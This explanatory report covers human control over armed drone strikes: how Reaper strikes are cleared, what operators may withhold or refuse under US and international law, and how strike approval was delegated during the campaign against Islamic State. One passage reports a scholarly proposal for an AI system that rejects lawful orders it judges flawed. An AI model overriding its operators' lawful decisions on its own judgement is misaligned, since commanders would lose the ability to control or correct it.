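# Human control over lethal force in drone operations: commanders, operators and the ability to refuse orders

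## How an armed drone strike is ordered and carried out

An armed drone is an aircraft that carries weapons but no people. Armed forces also call it a remotely piloted or unmanned aircraft. A crew on the ground flies it over a radio or satellite link and watches through its cameras. The United States first attempted a strike with one on 7 October 2001. By 2018, twenty-eight countries had armed drones and eleven had used them, according to a count cited in *Targeting Legality* (Holder, Minor and Mair, 2018).

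A person flies an armed drone and a person fires its weapon, so it usually counts as a weapon under human control, unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. But the operator, meaning the person who flies a drone or aims its weapon, rarely makes the final decision about the target. That decision belongs to a commander, someone with authority to order or approve a strike, who is normally not at the controls and may be on another continent. How much the operator can decide depends on the procedure. The US procedure for the MQ-9 Reaper is a useful example because the US military has published much of it.

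### The crew and the people behind it

The Reaper has a wingspan of 66 feet (20 metres), can fly for 27 hours and carries up to eight Hellfire missiles as well as guided bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*. Its two operators sit in a ground control station, often in the United States while the aircraft circles over the Middle East. The pilot, an officer, flies the aircraft, commands the mission and pulls the trigger. The sensor operator, who is enlisted, steers the camera and holds a laser on the target to guide the missile.

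A third person, the mission intelligence coordinator, works with the crew and links them to the unit they are supporting, according to Air Combat Command, the US Air Force headquarters responsible for combat aircraft. Clausen explains in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* that a separate team near the war zone handles the take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards* describes missions of more than twenty hours, with each crew flying for at most eight hours before another relieves it.

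Many more people support the crew. Holder and colleagues put the number at 180 to 200 for a single 24-hour patrol, including maintenance teams, technicians and the analysts who study the video. Few of them can order or stop a strike, but many can watch it. Gonzalez, a former sensor operator, told Coffee or Die, a magazine for veterans, that in every one of his engagements there were "multiple eyes watching what we are doing".

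### From request to clearance

The US Air Force calls a strike deliberate when staff officers plan it well in advance. They nominate a target, vet it and pass it through an air operations centre, which checks it against the rules. In a dynamic strike, somebody finds the target during a mission. Thompson's *Cleared hot* cites an officer of the 432nd Wing, which flies Reapers from Nevada, who said that most of the wing's strikes are dynamic. Crews carry out dynamic strikes under the procedures for close air support, in which aircraft help troops on the ground.

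A dynamic strike starts with the "customer", US crews' term for the unit or agency that chooses the target and requests the strike. The customer may give the crew something to look at, or the crew may find a possible target and report it. Either way, they communicate through a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), the qualified person who clears an aircraft to release a weapon and who speaks for the ground commander. The JTAC is sometimes a soldier near the front with a radio and a view of the enemy, but can also be far away. Brady (2020), a US Air Force major, gives an example from the war against Islamic State in which the controllers were hundreds of kilometres away on satellite radio and the nearest friendly troops were 40 kilometres from the target. At that distance, a controller can see the target only through a camera feed.

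The crew then watches the target, perhaps for hours. From above, the two operators can follow one person across a courtyard, but the closer they zoom, the less they see of the street outside. The coordinator adds intelligence from other sources, and analysts elsewhere study the same video and tell the crew what they think it shows. None of these people decides anything yet, but they influence the commander, who will know the scene largely through the video they send and how they describe it.

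The crew, analysts and JTAC next help identify the target, and the commander has to be satisfied with that judgement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), the US manual for such missions until a new edition appeared in 2019, defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. The Joint Chiefs name failure to identify the target as the primary cause of harm to civilians in close air support.

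While the crew keeps watch, the ground commander's staff estimate that harm. A specialist in weapons effects, whom the officers in Thompson's article call a targeteer, uses a computer model to estimate what a given weapon would do to the people and buildings around the target. If the likely harm is too great, a smaller weapon or another angle of attack may reduce it. The commander then weighs the remaining harm against the expected military gain, and may have to refer the decision to a higher level. According to the Joint Chiefs, the model does not account for a malfunctioning weapon or for "unknown transients", people who wander into the area after the analyst has finished. Whoever is watching the video just before the strike has to spot these people.

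The ground commander decides whether to strike, with advice from a military lawyer (in US usage, a judge advocate) on whether the attack would satisfy the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Holder and colleagues argue that this division of roles understates the lawyer's part, because if no strike goes ahead without legal advice, the advice is as much a component of the weapon as the trigger. The crew has little share in the legal discussion, which, in the sequence that Thompson's officers describe, takes place at the JTAC's end of the radio while the aircraft circles.

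As the last step, the ground commander takes the case to whoever holds target engagement authority, the power to approve an attack on a particular target. In Thompson's account, that was the first one-star general up the chain of command, though the level has varied between campaigns. The general may never speak to the crew. The process takes between a few minutes and several hours from first sighting to strike.

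After receiving approval, the JTAC reads the crew a standard nine-line brief, which gives the target's location, elevation and description, the position of friendly troops and any restrictions. The crew reads the critical lines back and checks that the location matches the target they expect. As the aircraft begins its attack run, the pilot calls "in", and the JTAC answers "cleared hot" or "abort". Sometimes the JTAC clears the crew for several attacks within fixed limits of time, place and target, and the crew then chooses when to release each weapon.

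Clearance is permission to release a weapon, but the pilot must also consent before it can leave the aircraft. The Royal Air Force (RAF), which has flown its own Reapers, says on its website that a Reaper cannot use its weapons unless the flight crew commands it to. It adds that keeping the risk to civilians low "may include deciding not to release a weapon" (quoted in The Aviationist's *RAF Reaper Drone Footage Shows The Moment A Hellfire Missile Stops A Public Execution*, 2017).

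The American manual is less clear on this. In the same paragraph, the Joint Chiefs call a strike a "two-way dialogue and agreement" between the aircrew and the JTAC and write that aircrew "should interpret a CAS [close air support] brief as an order". The two statements can be reconciled. The brief obliges the crew to begin the attack, but they may fire only after clearance, and before firing they must make sure that they have the right target and that nothing has changed. This leaves the pilot some room for judgement, but the manual does not specify how much.

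It is clearer about blame. If the crew have told the ground commander everything relevant and have the correct target in view, the commander, not the crew, is responsible for the result. By implication, a crew who noticed a child and kept quiet would lose that protection.

### Release, and the seconds of flight

The final steps of a strike go quickly. AFCENT, the US Air Force command for the Middle East, has published the calls from one strike on a vehicle full of explosives that was about a minute away from friendly troops. The crew had under two minutes to coordinate and decide. "Cleared hot" came first, then "Lasing target" as the laser went on, "Rifle" as the missile left the aircraft, "25 seconds" for its flight time, and "Splash" at impact.

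The missile flies to the laser spot, so during those 25 seconds the sensor operator can still divert it by moving the spot onto empty ground. The manual calls this a post-launch abort, and it is also known as "shift cold". A crew did this near Shaddadi in Syria on 9 September 2015, according to the US Defense Department statement in BBC's *How "shift cold" works*. A coalition drone had fired at an Islamic State checkpoint when a motorcycle carrying civilians came up the road, and the crew steered the missile into a nearby field.

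The Joint Chiefs had set conditions on this option in a 2014 manual. Before launch, a commander must approve the alternative impact point and the circumstances in which the crew may use it, and "silence is not consent". The decision has to come very early, because flight times are usually under 30 seconds and any delay leaves less room to steer. The Hellfire is suitable, but the manual advises against trying this with the Paveway II, a laser-guided bomb. Officers may present the option to decision-makers only as a last resort, not as a way of reducing civilian harm. In Thompson's article, the JTAC gives the order and the sensor operator carries it out. In the Shaddadi strike, according to the Defense Department, the crew made the choice themselves and found the field while the missile was in the air. That is more latitude than the manual allowed, unless a commander had approved the spot beforehand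 and the department's statement left this out.

The aircraft usually stays in the area after impact. The crew reports what the camera shows, which can include human remains and people running to them, and the commander judges whether the attack worked and whether to order another. An overhead camera can show that a vehicle has burned, but it is much worse at showing who was inside.

### How a small battlefield drone differs

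The typical armed drone in the war in Ukraine, unlike the Reaper, is a small first-person-view craft with several rotors and an explosive charge, which an operator flies using video goggles. A second person may navigate or prepare the munitions. The battery lasts for minutes, the range is commonly a matter of kilometres, and the operators work from a cellar or dugout that the enemy can hit. Often another drone has found the target. Video from both drones can go to a command post, where an officer picks targets and talks to the operator during the flight.

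Many of these drones are themselves the munition, so the operator does not release a weapon as a separate step. The operator consents to the strike by continuing to steer toward the target, and can turn the drone away until the last second if the video link holds. There is seldom time to watch a target for as long as a Reaper crew would, or to consult a lawyer and formally estimate civilian harm before each attack. Far fewer people are therefore involved, and the operator does more of the work alone. But a superior may be watching the video as closely as any general watches a Reaper's.

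### What an operator can do about a strike

"Refusing" could describe several different acts by an operator during this sequence, the mildest of which is voicing doubt. The Conversation's *Killing with drones is not easy* describes an RAF crew who had identified a Taliban fighter in Afghanistan, several thousand miles away from them. They had legal approval and were about to fire when the sensor operator thought he glimpsed a second person at the edge of the picture. The pilot had seen nothing, and the rules of engagement allowed them to shoot, but they talked it over. Voicing doubt is not disobedience, and under the American manual, crews are expected to report what they see. But it affects the strike only if the pilot, the JTAC or a commander acts on it.

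An operator can go a step further by withholding, which means declining to take a particular shot while staying on the mission. In an interview reproduced in Geographical Imaginations' *The Grim Reaper*, an RAF crew member called Josh describes the kind of case in which this comes up. An armed man had come out of a compound as friendly troops approached, and the crew had every approval they needed. "But the tiny details weren't right," Josh said. After withholding, a crew may still be able to take the shot later, since the camera stays on the man and they can be cleared again, or they may lose the chance because he walks into a crowd.

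A crew can divert a missile in flight only if the weapon allows it, and only after the pilot has consented to the strike. Under the American manual, the crew also needs advance authority to do so. Diverting the missile can save someone who has just come into view, but the crew may still strike the original target because a Reaper may be carrying several more missiles.

Refusal, in the strict sense, means openly declining to carry out an order or take part in a mission. Soldiers have a legal duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, one that would be obviously illegal to a person of ordinary understanding. In other cases, refusal can lead to the operator being reassigned, prosecuted or otherwise removed from the task or unit.

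None of this necessarily prevents the strike, because someone else can carry it out, and drone crews are unusually easy to replace in mid-flight. Air Marshal Greg Bagwell, a former RAF commander, told Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, that when one nation's rules forbid its aircraft to attack, another nation's aircraft takes over. With an unmanned system, he said, "you can do that by just changing who is in the chair", though he added that it was "not quite that simple". The US Air Force does something similar on training flights over war zones. If the crew at the controls are not qualified to strike, a qualified pilot takes the seat when the time comes to fire, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

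Bagwell was talking about national rules and the magazine about training, so neither is evidence that commanders replace people who object. But both show that a mission can continue after a change of pilot, and an objector would be no harder to replace. A sensor operator can also stop a strike without disobeying any order, by raising doubts that persuade the general to call it off.

### Meaningful human control

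Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, not only machines, make informed and effective decisions about the use of force. To be informed, a person must know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the attack. To be effective, the decision must come in time to change what happens, and the weapon, or whoever else is involved, must respond to it. The rest of the definition is disputed, including whether the requirement applies to each operator or to the military organisation as a whole. The phrase is used mainly in the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross warned states on 18 November 2026 to "act now to preserve" such control. UN talks on these weapons ended that week with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree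 to more talks* (2026).

The number of people involved in a Reaper strike does not show whose decisions affected the outcome. People watch, identify, estimate, advise, approve, clear and fire, which seems to give a Reaper ample human control compared with an autonomous weapon. But command may be so centralised that the operator only carries out a choice made elsewhere. Operators who disobey may be replaced by others who will obey, and superiors watching the live video can intervene as soon as an operator hesitates. Under these conditions, some person may well control the strike, but that does not mean the pilot who fires could have refused, or that a refusal would have delayed the missile for longer than it takes to replace the pilot.

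## What law and military doctrine allow an operator to refuse

The law on obeying orders predates drones and has no special rule for the people who fly them. A Reaper pilot in Nevada has the same duties as an infantry officer to obey orders and to refuse to commit a crime. The written rules set out what an operator may refuse, what an operator must refuse, and what punishment can follow a wrong choice, but not how often operators refuse or how commanders treat those who do. The public rules are also incomplete because the US military classifies many of its rules of engagement, which set the conditions for using force in a campaign. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) draws only on public documents and warns that the classified rules may contain more about operators' tasks.

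### Disobedience and its penalties

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, a federal statute, makes disobedience a crime for US service members. The Manual for Courts-Martial explains how military courts apply the Code. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers whose clients have received doubtful orders, reprints the relevant parts of both.

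Under the manual, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and anyone who disobeys does so "at the subordinate's peril". The inference does not extend to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. If a refusal leads to a trial, the military judge decides whether the order was lawful. "The dictates of a person's conscience, religion, or personal philosophy" cannot excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order.

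Article 90 of the code covers the most serious of the ordinary disobedience offences, wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer. The order must be directed specifically at the subordinate, as Lawfare, a website on national security law, points out. Breaking a general regulation falls under Article 92 instead. The order must also require a particular act, so telling someone to do their duty is not enough. The subordinate must know about the order, know who gave it, and defy it on purpose, so a pilot who misses the moment to fire because of confusion has not committed this offence.

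According to the U.S. Code's *Willfully disobeying superior commissioned officer* (2024), the maximum penalty for this offence in time of war is death. "Time of war" here means a war that Congress has declared or hostilities the president has found to amount to one. Otherwise the maximum is a dishonourable discharge, loss of all pay and allowances, and five years' confinement. Under Article 92, failing to obey some other lawful order carries at most a bad-conduct discharge, the same loss of pay and allowances, and six months' confinement.

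These articles affect the two members of a Reaper crew differently. The sensor operator is enlisted and the pilot is an officer, so a sensor operator who refuses the pilot's order to put the laser on a building risks the five-year sentence. The pilot's position depends on who gives the order. A JTAC may be a sergeant, and Article 90 does not cover an officer who disobeys a sergeant. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted crews to treat the ground commander's intent and approval, when relayed by a JTAC, as coming directly from the commander. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the method of transmission does not matter as long as the subordinate can understand the order. A sergeant can therefore relay a colonel's order, and a pilot who refuses it knowing where it came from may be defying the colonel. A civilian customer cannot give such an order, because it must come from a member of the armed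 forces.

### When an operator must refuse

The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual requires service members to refuse an order to violate the law of war if the order is clearly illegal or if they know it is illegal. Its examples are orders to fire on shipwrecked people and orders to kill defenceless people who have submitted and are under effective control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states a similar international rule, that every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order.

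Courts developed this rule in cases where nobody present could have mistaken what was happening. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* cites three of them in discussing a US strike in September 2025 that reportedly killed two men clinging to a wreck. In 1921 a German court convicted members of a U-boat crew for firing on lifeboats from a Canadian hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*. The court held that subordinates can normally assume that an order is legal, but not when everybody knows that such an order is against the law. A British military court in Hamburg later tried a U-boat crew who had killed survivors of a Greek ship, the *Peleus*. The judge advocate conceded that no sailor carries a library of international law, but said that the illegality must have been obvious to "the most rudimentary intelligence". In the third case, a court-martial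 convicted William Calley, a US Army lieutenant, of murdering 22 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. The appeal court called a soldier "a reasoning agent" and asked what a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

Drone operators rarely get an order whose illegality is that easy to see. The U-boat crews had the lifeboats in front of them. A Reaper crew may see a man beside a truck and have to rely on intelligence that other people gathered to know whether he is a fighter they may lawfully kill or a mechanic. The Law of War Manual does not require subordinates to screen orders for questionable points of law, and it lets them presume that an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. The duty to refuse is also limited when the subordinate is not competent to judge whether the order breaks the law. An operator might still recognise a clearly criminal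 order from what is on the screen, such as an order to fire again at wounded people who are plainly out of the fight.

Many orders fall between the lawful and the manifestly unlawful. A court might hear evidence and argument and decide that such an order was illegal, even though no ordinary person would have recognized that at the time. The table shows what the American rules mean for the operator in each case.

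| The order was | An operator who obeyed | An operator who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | has committed no crime | is open to conviction for disobedience |
| Unlawful, but neither obviously so nor known to be | has an excuse | has not committed the offence of disobedience |
| Manifestly unlawful, or known to be unlawful | is open to conviction for the resulting crime | has done what the law requires |

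An operator who is unsure whether an order is lawful, but sees nothing obviously criminal in it, can obey without legal risk but can be prosecuted for refusing unless a judge later finds that the order was unlawful. An operator who cared only about avoiding prosecution would therefore obey every order that was not plainly criminal.

Under Article 33 of the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), someone who commits a crime under orders remains responsible unless three conditions are all met: they had a legal obligation to obey, they did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the exception matters mainly for war crimes. Both Article 33 and the American rule leave a narrow defence for people who did not know, and could not have been expected to know,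 that the order was illegal, although Just Security describes both as excluding a defence of superior orders.

Article 33 matters more to a British crew than to an American one, because the United Kingdom has joined the ICC and the United States has not. But it would not help a British crew much in deciding whether to refuse an order, because it concerns the guilt of people who obeyed and does not protect anyone from punishment for refusing.

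Some countries give soldiers wider grounds for refusal. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard write that a soldier in the United States may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while in Germany an order must also be compatible with human dignity and be of use for military service. Their account of American law is slightly too strict, because a soldier cannot be convicted of disobeying an unlawful order even if its unlawfulness is not obvious. Even so, a German operator could object that an order violated human dignity without having to show that it was a crime.

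### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

An attack can become unlawful after it has been approved. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions an attacker must take. Under paragraph 2(b), the attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Grimal and Pollard connect the duty to take precautions with the duty to disobey. A crew required to stop an attack that has become unlawful may have to act against instructions.

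It is less clear whether paragraph 2(b) binds the crew at all. Paragraph 2(a), which covers verifying targets and choosing weapons, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Paragraph 2(b) states that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" but does not specify by whom. On a narrow reading, it binds only the same planners and decision-makers, and the crew only have to report what they see. A wider reading includes the crew, on the view that the drafters left out the reference to planners because new facts usually become apparent to the people carrying out the attack. The British armed forces' manual on the law of armed conflict takes the wider view that people who only carry out an attack must also cancel or suspend it if the target turns out to be one they may not attack.

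The wider reading fits the purpose of the rule better. In 1977 a bomber pilot might have been the only person able to see that a supposed barracks was a school, and a duty that applied only to planners would not have protected the children inside. Drones weaken this argument a little, since the commander may be watching the same video and can call off the strike directly. But the sensor operator controls the camera and may notice something that a commander watching many screens misses.

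Even if the duty binds operators, they cannot always judge whether it applies. They can see that a civilian has arrived, but they cannot tell whether the expected harm is excessive without also knowing the target's military importance, which the commander may have assessed using intelligence they have never seen. A crew can justify suspending an attack more easily than cancelling it, because suspending it gives the commander time to consider the civilian's arrival.

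Russell notes in *Command and Consequence* that the United States is not a party to the protocol. But the ICRC considers the duty to cancel or suspend an attack binding on all states as customary law, and American doctrine reaches a similar result. In their 2014 manual, the Joint Chiefs told everyone involved in close air support to make every effort to identify civilians before a weapon is released, and made them all responsible for positively identifying the target. Aircrew remain responsible for avoiding civilian casualties even after a call of "troops in contact", which means that friendly soldiers are under effective fire.

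### Clearance and orders in air-support doctrine

Besides "cleared hot" and "abort", the same manual lists other JTAC calls. "Continue" lets the pilot carry on with the run but does not yet permit weapon release, "continue dry" rules out release, and "cleared to engage" clears several attacks at once. None of the calls is a command to fire. "Cleared hot" gives permission, so a pilot who hears it and does not fire has not broken a command. Clearance does create an expectation that the pilot will fire, because the JTAC may say "cleared" only when a weapon is to be delivered.

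In Brady's example from the war against Islamic State, the approval, the instructions and the clearance arrive separately. The controller tells the pilot, "we've got approval to strike the convoy you found", and specifies the bombs, the spacing between them and the direction of attack. He then adds, "Expect weapons clearance on final". At that point a commander has approved the strike and the pilot must set up the attack as briefed, but is not yet allowed to release a weapon.

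The Joint Chiefs also let the crew stop an attack that others have approved. After the pilot calls "in", everyone else on the radio is supposed to stay silent until the joint terminal attack controller gives clearance or aborts, except that "anyone can and should call an abort at any time they deem necessary". The pilot and sensor operator can therefore each call an abort without permission from anyone above them. In context, "anyone" seems to mean anyone on that radio net, so the rule would not help an analyst who can only type messages.

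An abort or a withheld shot ends only that pass. A clearance is useful only briefly, because the aircraft soon leaves the position from which it can hit the target. If the pilot hesitates for long enough, the opportunity is lost without anyone having refused. The JTAC can then ask for another attack and, when controlling each attack individually, must clear it again. Both the pilot and the commander get to decide again on every pass.

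*Less Is More* (Brady, 2021) dates the manual's first edition to 1995 and its latest to 2019, so the 2014 wording may not match the rule that crews follow today. The manual is also doctrine, not law. In the preface, the Joint Chiefs call it authoritative but let commanders, though not crews, depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it. A commander who overrode an abort might be breaking doctrine without giving an unlawful order.

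A direct order to strike would leave the pilot much less room to refuse. Suppose the pilot has withheld fire twice, and a superior officer who has seen the video radios, "Destroy that vehicle now." Article 90 covers this order because it requires a specific act, comes from a superior and is addressed to one person. The pilot can still answer with facts, such as that the vehicle is the wrong one, the laser has failed, or someone has just walked up to it. If none of these is true and the pilot refuses only because they think the strike is wrong, the refusal could be a crime. The manual does not specify how often commanders give such direct orders, and its procedures do not require them, since the brief and the clearance are normally enough.

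### A child in the frame, and a doubt about the intelligence

A hypothetical Reaper crew has read back the brief for a strike on a man standing beside a motorcycle, and the JTAC has called "cleared hot". Just before the pilot fires, a child comes round the corner of a wall and walks towards the man.

The crew can withhold fire without disobeying an order. The clearance did not oblige them to fire, either of them may call an abort, and the commander approved a strike with no child present. Keeping quiet about the child would be legally riskier. Article 92 also punishes dereliction of duty, and a court can use operating manuals as evidence that someone knew their duty. If neglect of duty leads to a death, the maximum penalty is a bad-conduct discharge, loss of all pay and eighteen months' confinement. Once the missile is in flight, the crew may divert it only with advance approval.

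Now suppose the commander looks at the video, decides that the man is important enough to justify the risk to the child, and orders the crew to fire. The crew now have a much weaker legal case for refusing. The child is not the target, and the law of armed conflict allows an attack that will probably kill a civilian so long as the expected harm is not excessive. Reasonable officers could disagree about whether it is, and the commander probably knows more about the man than the crew do, so the order is probably not manifestly unlawful. The crew may carry it out without committing a crime, and they risk punishment if they refuse. They would have a much stronger case if the commander had told them to aim at the child, or if the man had dropped his rifle and was clearly surrendering.

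In another hypothetical strike, the customer has told the crew that a man in a courtyard makes bombs, based on an intercepted phone call. The sensor operator has watched him for two days and seen him mend a bicycle and feed his goats. Nobody unexpected appears, but she suspects that the phone belongs to someone else. She cannot listen to the call or question whoever supplied the number.

The operator can report what she has seen and ask what the identification is based on. The standard is "reasonable certainty", and as a participant she shares responsibility for meeting it. A conscientious commander might then wait another day. But if she is told that the intelligence is solid, the rules give her almost no other way to object, because her suspicion is not specific knowledge that the order is illegal, and she is not competent, in the Law of War Manual's sense, to evaluate intelligence she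 cannot see. If she helps to fire the missile and the man turns out to be a farmer, the law will almost certainly excuse her.

If the operator who doubts the phone call refuses the order, even proof that the man was a farmer might not clear her. The law of armed conflict judges an attack on the information reasonably available at the time, so an order based on a reasonable mistake can be lawful even if the man was a civilian. She has only her own judgement against the commander's, and the rules usually favour the commander. The sensor operator who saw the child could point to something on the screen that the commander had not yet considered.

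### Punishment now, judgement later

An operator must decide whether to obey an order before a court can rule on whether it was lawful. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, an order requires immediate compliance unless it expressly or implicitly allows a delay. If the operator says that they will not obey and makes no move to comply, the disobedience is complete. The judge who decides whether the order was lawful hears the case long after the strike and has time to read the documents and listen to lawyers.

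The operator cannot get that ruling in advance. The Orders Project puts service members in touch with lawyers, and the US naval services' handbook advises them to consult the command's legal adviser when appropriate. Legal advice of this kind is useful to someone who expects to deploy next month, but a crew with two minutes to fire cannot call a lawyer. The military lawyer on the strike is with the commander and has normally already given advice.

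A commander can also act against an operator without going to court. In his foreword to the sourcebook, Franklin Rosenblatt, the president of the National Institute of Military Justice, warns that disobeying a lawful order can lead to "adverse personnel or disciplinary action". A commander can take a pilot off the mission, or off flying duty, without any finding that the order was lawful. This can happen within minutes of a refusal, and the next pilot receives the same order.

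Obeying an order to commit a serious crime risks a heavier punishment than refusing it. Russell emphasises that service members may be punished for disobeying lawful orders and also for obeying unlawful ones. Under the military code, unlawful killing is murder, which carries far more than five years in prison. The court in the *Peleus* case sentenced the U-boat's commander and two others to death. Punishment for obeying is less likely, though, because someone has to discover the crime, establish who took part and be willing to prosecute. In the *Peleus* case, that happened because Germany had lost the war. The *Llandovery Castle* court also put the principal guilt on the commander who gave the order and allowed his subordinates some mitigation because of the pressure to obey.

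### Which human the policies on autonomy protect

The stated purpose of the rules on autonomous weapons is to preserve a human role in the use of force, which might suggest that they protect operators better. The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that "commanders and operators" can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is an internal policy rather than a statute, so the department can change it without Congress.

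Firlej and Taeihagh found that US officials avoided the term "human control" because it could suggest that a person must direct the machine continuously. The directive concentrates on how engineers design and test a weapon, but it also covers weapons in use. If a weapon cannot complete an attack in line with the operator's intentions, it should stop or request further input from the operator. Most of this has little to do with a Reaper crew, because the directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand. It lists laser-guided munitions as an example, which fits a Hellfire that follows the sensor operator's laser.

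The directive's phrase "commanders and operators" could mean that both must be able to exercise judgement, or that the military may divide the judgement between them as it sees fit. The second reading seems closer to American practice. If a general chooses the target and a pilot fires on instruction, a person has exercised judgement over the use of force. The directive does not also require that the pilot be free to refuse.

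At UN talks on autonomous weapons, US diplomats argued against equating control with judgement. They described an operator who controls every part of a weapon but is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes that the weapon recommends. Such an operator, they argued, would be exercising little if any judgement. The description would also fit an operator who approves whatever a commander recommends. In that case, however, the commander has presumably exercised some judgement, and the directive seems to accept this.

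Grimal and Pollard propose giving an AI system more power to refuse orders than an American pilot has. Their system would continuously check each order for proportionality and look for signs that the person giving it was acting out of revenge or self-preservation. It would reject an order that showed human error even if it complied with the law of armed conflict. An American pilot who refused a lawful order because the general who gave it seemed vengeful would be guilty of disobedience.

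International negotiations have not settled who should exercise control, since the UN talks ended in November 2026 without a firm commitment from states. If a rule required only a human decision, a general who approved each target would satisfy it, even if the pilot could not refuse to fire.

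## How command, live video and staffing work in deployed drone forces

In August 2014 the United States began bombing Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria. Over the next two and a half years, the US military moved the power to approve strikes from a four-star general in Florida to colonels in Iraq and, according to the New York Times, to sergeants in Syria. Journalists, researchers and former participants have described who chose the targets, who watched the strikes and what happened when people objected.

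### Who chose the targets and who approved them

In the campaign against the Islamic State, most air support for local ground forces went through strike cells, small staffs that gather video and intelligence, select targets and direct strikes by several aircraft. RAND's *The Air War Against the Islamic State*, which drew on interviews with more than 50 participants, found that the joint terminal attack controllers in these cells worked at secure bases behind the front. The main cells in Iraq, in Baghdad and Erbil, had staffs of about 50, while the special operations cells in Syria ran around the clock with about 20.

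Approval was slow at first. For the first year, only a four-star general could approve a strike that might cause significant civilian casualties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gradualism to a Fault* (2021). Military spokesman Steve Warren said in Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016) that officers in Baghdad no longer had to send requests "all the way to Tampa" and that the rank needed for approval depended on how many civilians a strike put at risk. The table shows how far down the ranks this authority moved in the following months.

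| From | Who could approve strikes |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | A four-star general in Tampa, if significant civilian casualties were possible |
| September 2015 | The three-star task force commander, and the one-star generals over the Baghdad and Erbil cells |
| March 2016 | Colonels, lieutenant colonels and at least one captain, for some calls for fire |
| About September 2016 | Colonels in the Baghdad and Erbil cells |
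| 26 December 2016 | Commanders of advisory teams that could control a strike themselves |

The March 2016 entry comes from Colonel Brett Sylvia, who commanded a brigade in Iraq. *Task force commander recalls assisting Iraqi troops in drive on Mosul* (Vergun, 2017) reported his account for the US Army. The entry does not fit well with the later ones, because in it a captain has authority months before colonels in the cells receive it in the magazine's account. Sylvia may have been referring to artillery as well as aircraft, since his brigade fired about 6,000 shells.

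Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who took command of the campaign in August 2016, issued the December order. *US changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017), an Associated Press report published by CFJC Today, describes a strike request made under the order. An Iraqi general under mortar fire near Mosul phoned his American adviser, Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, who called colleagues at another forward base and asked them to find the mortar from the air and destroy it. Browning said that a few months earlier the request would have gone "through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad".

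RAND found that the strike cells still approved the vast majority of air strikes after the order, because they could usually do it faster than commanders on the ground. Approval had moved down several ranks, but most targets still came from a few cells. Combining central target selection with low-level approval removes a check. When a cell in Baghdad needed a general in Florida to agree, the person who wanted the strike had to persuade somebody outside the cell. A colonel on the cell's own night shift is easier to reach and may share the staff's view of the target.

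None of these changes affected the pilot's power to withhold, whether a general or a colonel had approved the target.

Townsend defended the new rules in March 2017, after a strike in western Mosul probably killed civilians. The Washington Times (2017) reported that he called them "relatively minor adjustments" and denied that they had caused the recent rise in civilian deaths. The changes had begun under President Obama, though Townsend later told TIME that President Trump's "total authorization" had let the military fight more aggressively. In The Daily Signal's *In Shift From Obama, Trump Leans on Military in Fight Against Terrorism*, former Pentagon official Andrew Exum said that a commander can delegate authority but not risk, because the United States takes the blame for a bad strike no matter who approved it.

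### Talon Anvil

The most extensive reported delegation was in a secret strike cell called Talon Anvil. Dave Philipps, Eric Schmitt and Mark Mazzetti described it in the New York Times in December 2021, and Countercurrents' *Secret U.S. Drone Strikes Massacred Civilians in Syria, Claims Report* (2021) reprints much of their article. Their main sources were four current and former military officials who had dealt with the cell on hundreds of strikes and spoke anonymously because nearly everything it did was classified.

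The Talon Anvil cell operated from 2014 to 2019, first in Erbil and later in Syria, at a disused cement plant and a housing complex. Soldiers from Delta Force, an elite US Army unit trained for raids, ran it, at times with fewer than 20 people. They controlled a fleet of Predator and Reaper drones and also called in strikes by other coalition aircraft. A second cell worked with the CIA to hunt Islamic State's leaders, often following one person for days or weeks, and accounted for a small fraction of the strikes. In the Fresh Air radio interview *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, Philipps estimated that Talon Anvil launched 80 or 90 per cent of strikes, though he had no exact count. His estimate probably applies to Syria, since the Baghdad and Erbil cells handled much of the bombing in Iraq.

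When Townsend delegated strike approval to commanders on the scene, the special operations task force in Syria effectively delegated it further, to the senior enlisted Delta soldier on shift, usually a sergeant first class or a master sergeant. That soldier's cell then both requested strikes from drone crews in Nevada and approved them.

The sergeant still had to follow the rules for offensive strikes, which often meant keeping a drone over the target for hours to identify the enemy and look for civilians. Two former members of the task force said that in early 2017 the cell began to call nearly every strike self-defence. The rules for defending troops under imminent threat were much looser and allowed a strike within minutes. The cell reasoned that if it could hit a target at the front, it could also hit one 100 miles away that could reach the front later. According to two officers who knew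 the classified rules, those rules warned against using self-defence to get round the limits on offensive strikes.

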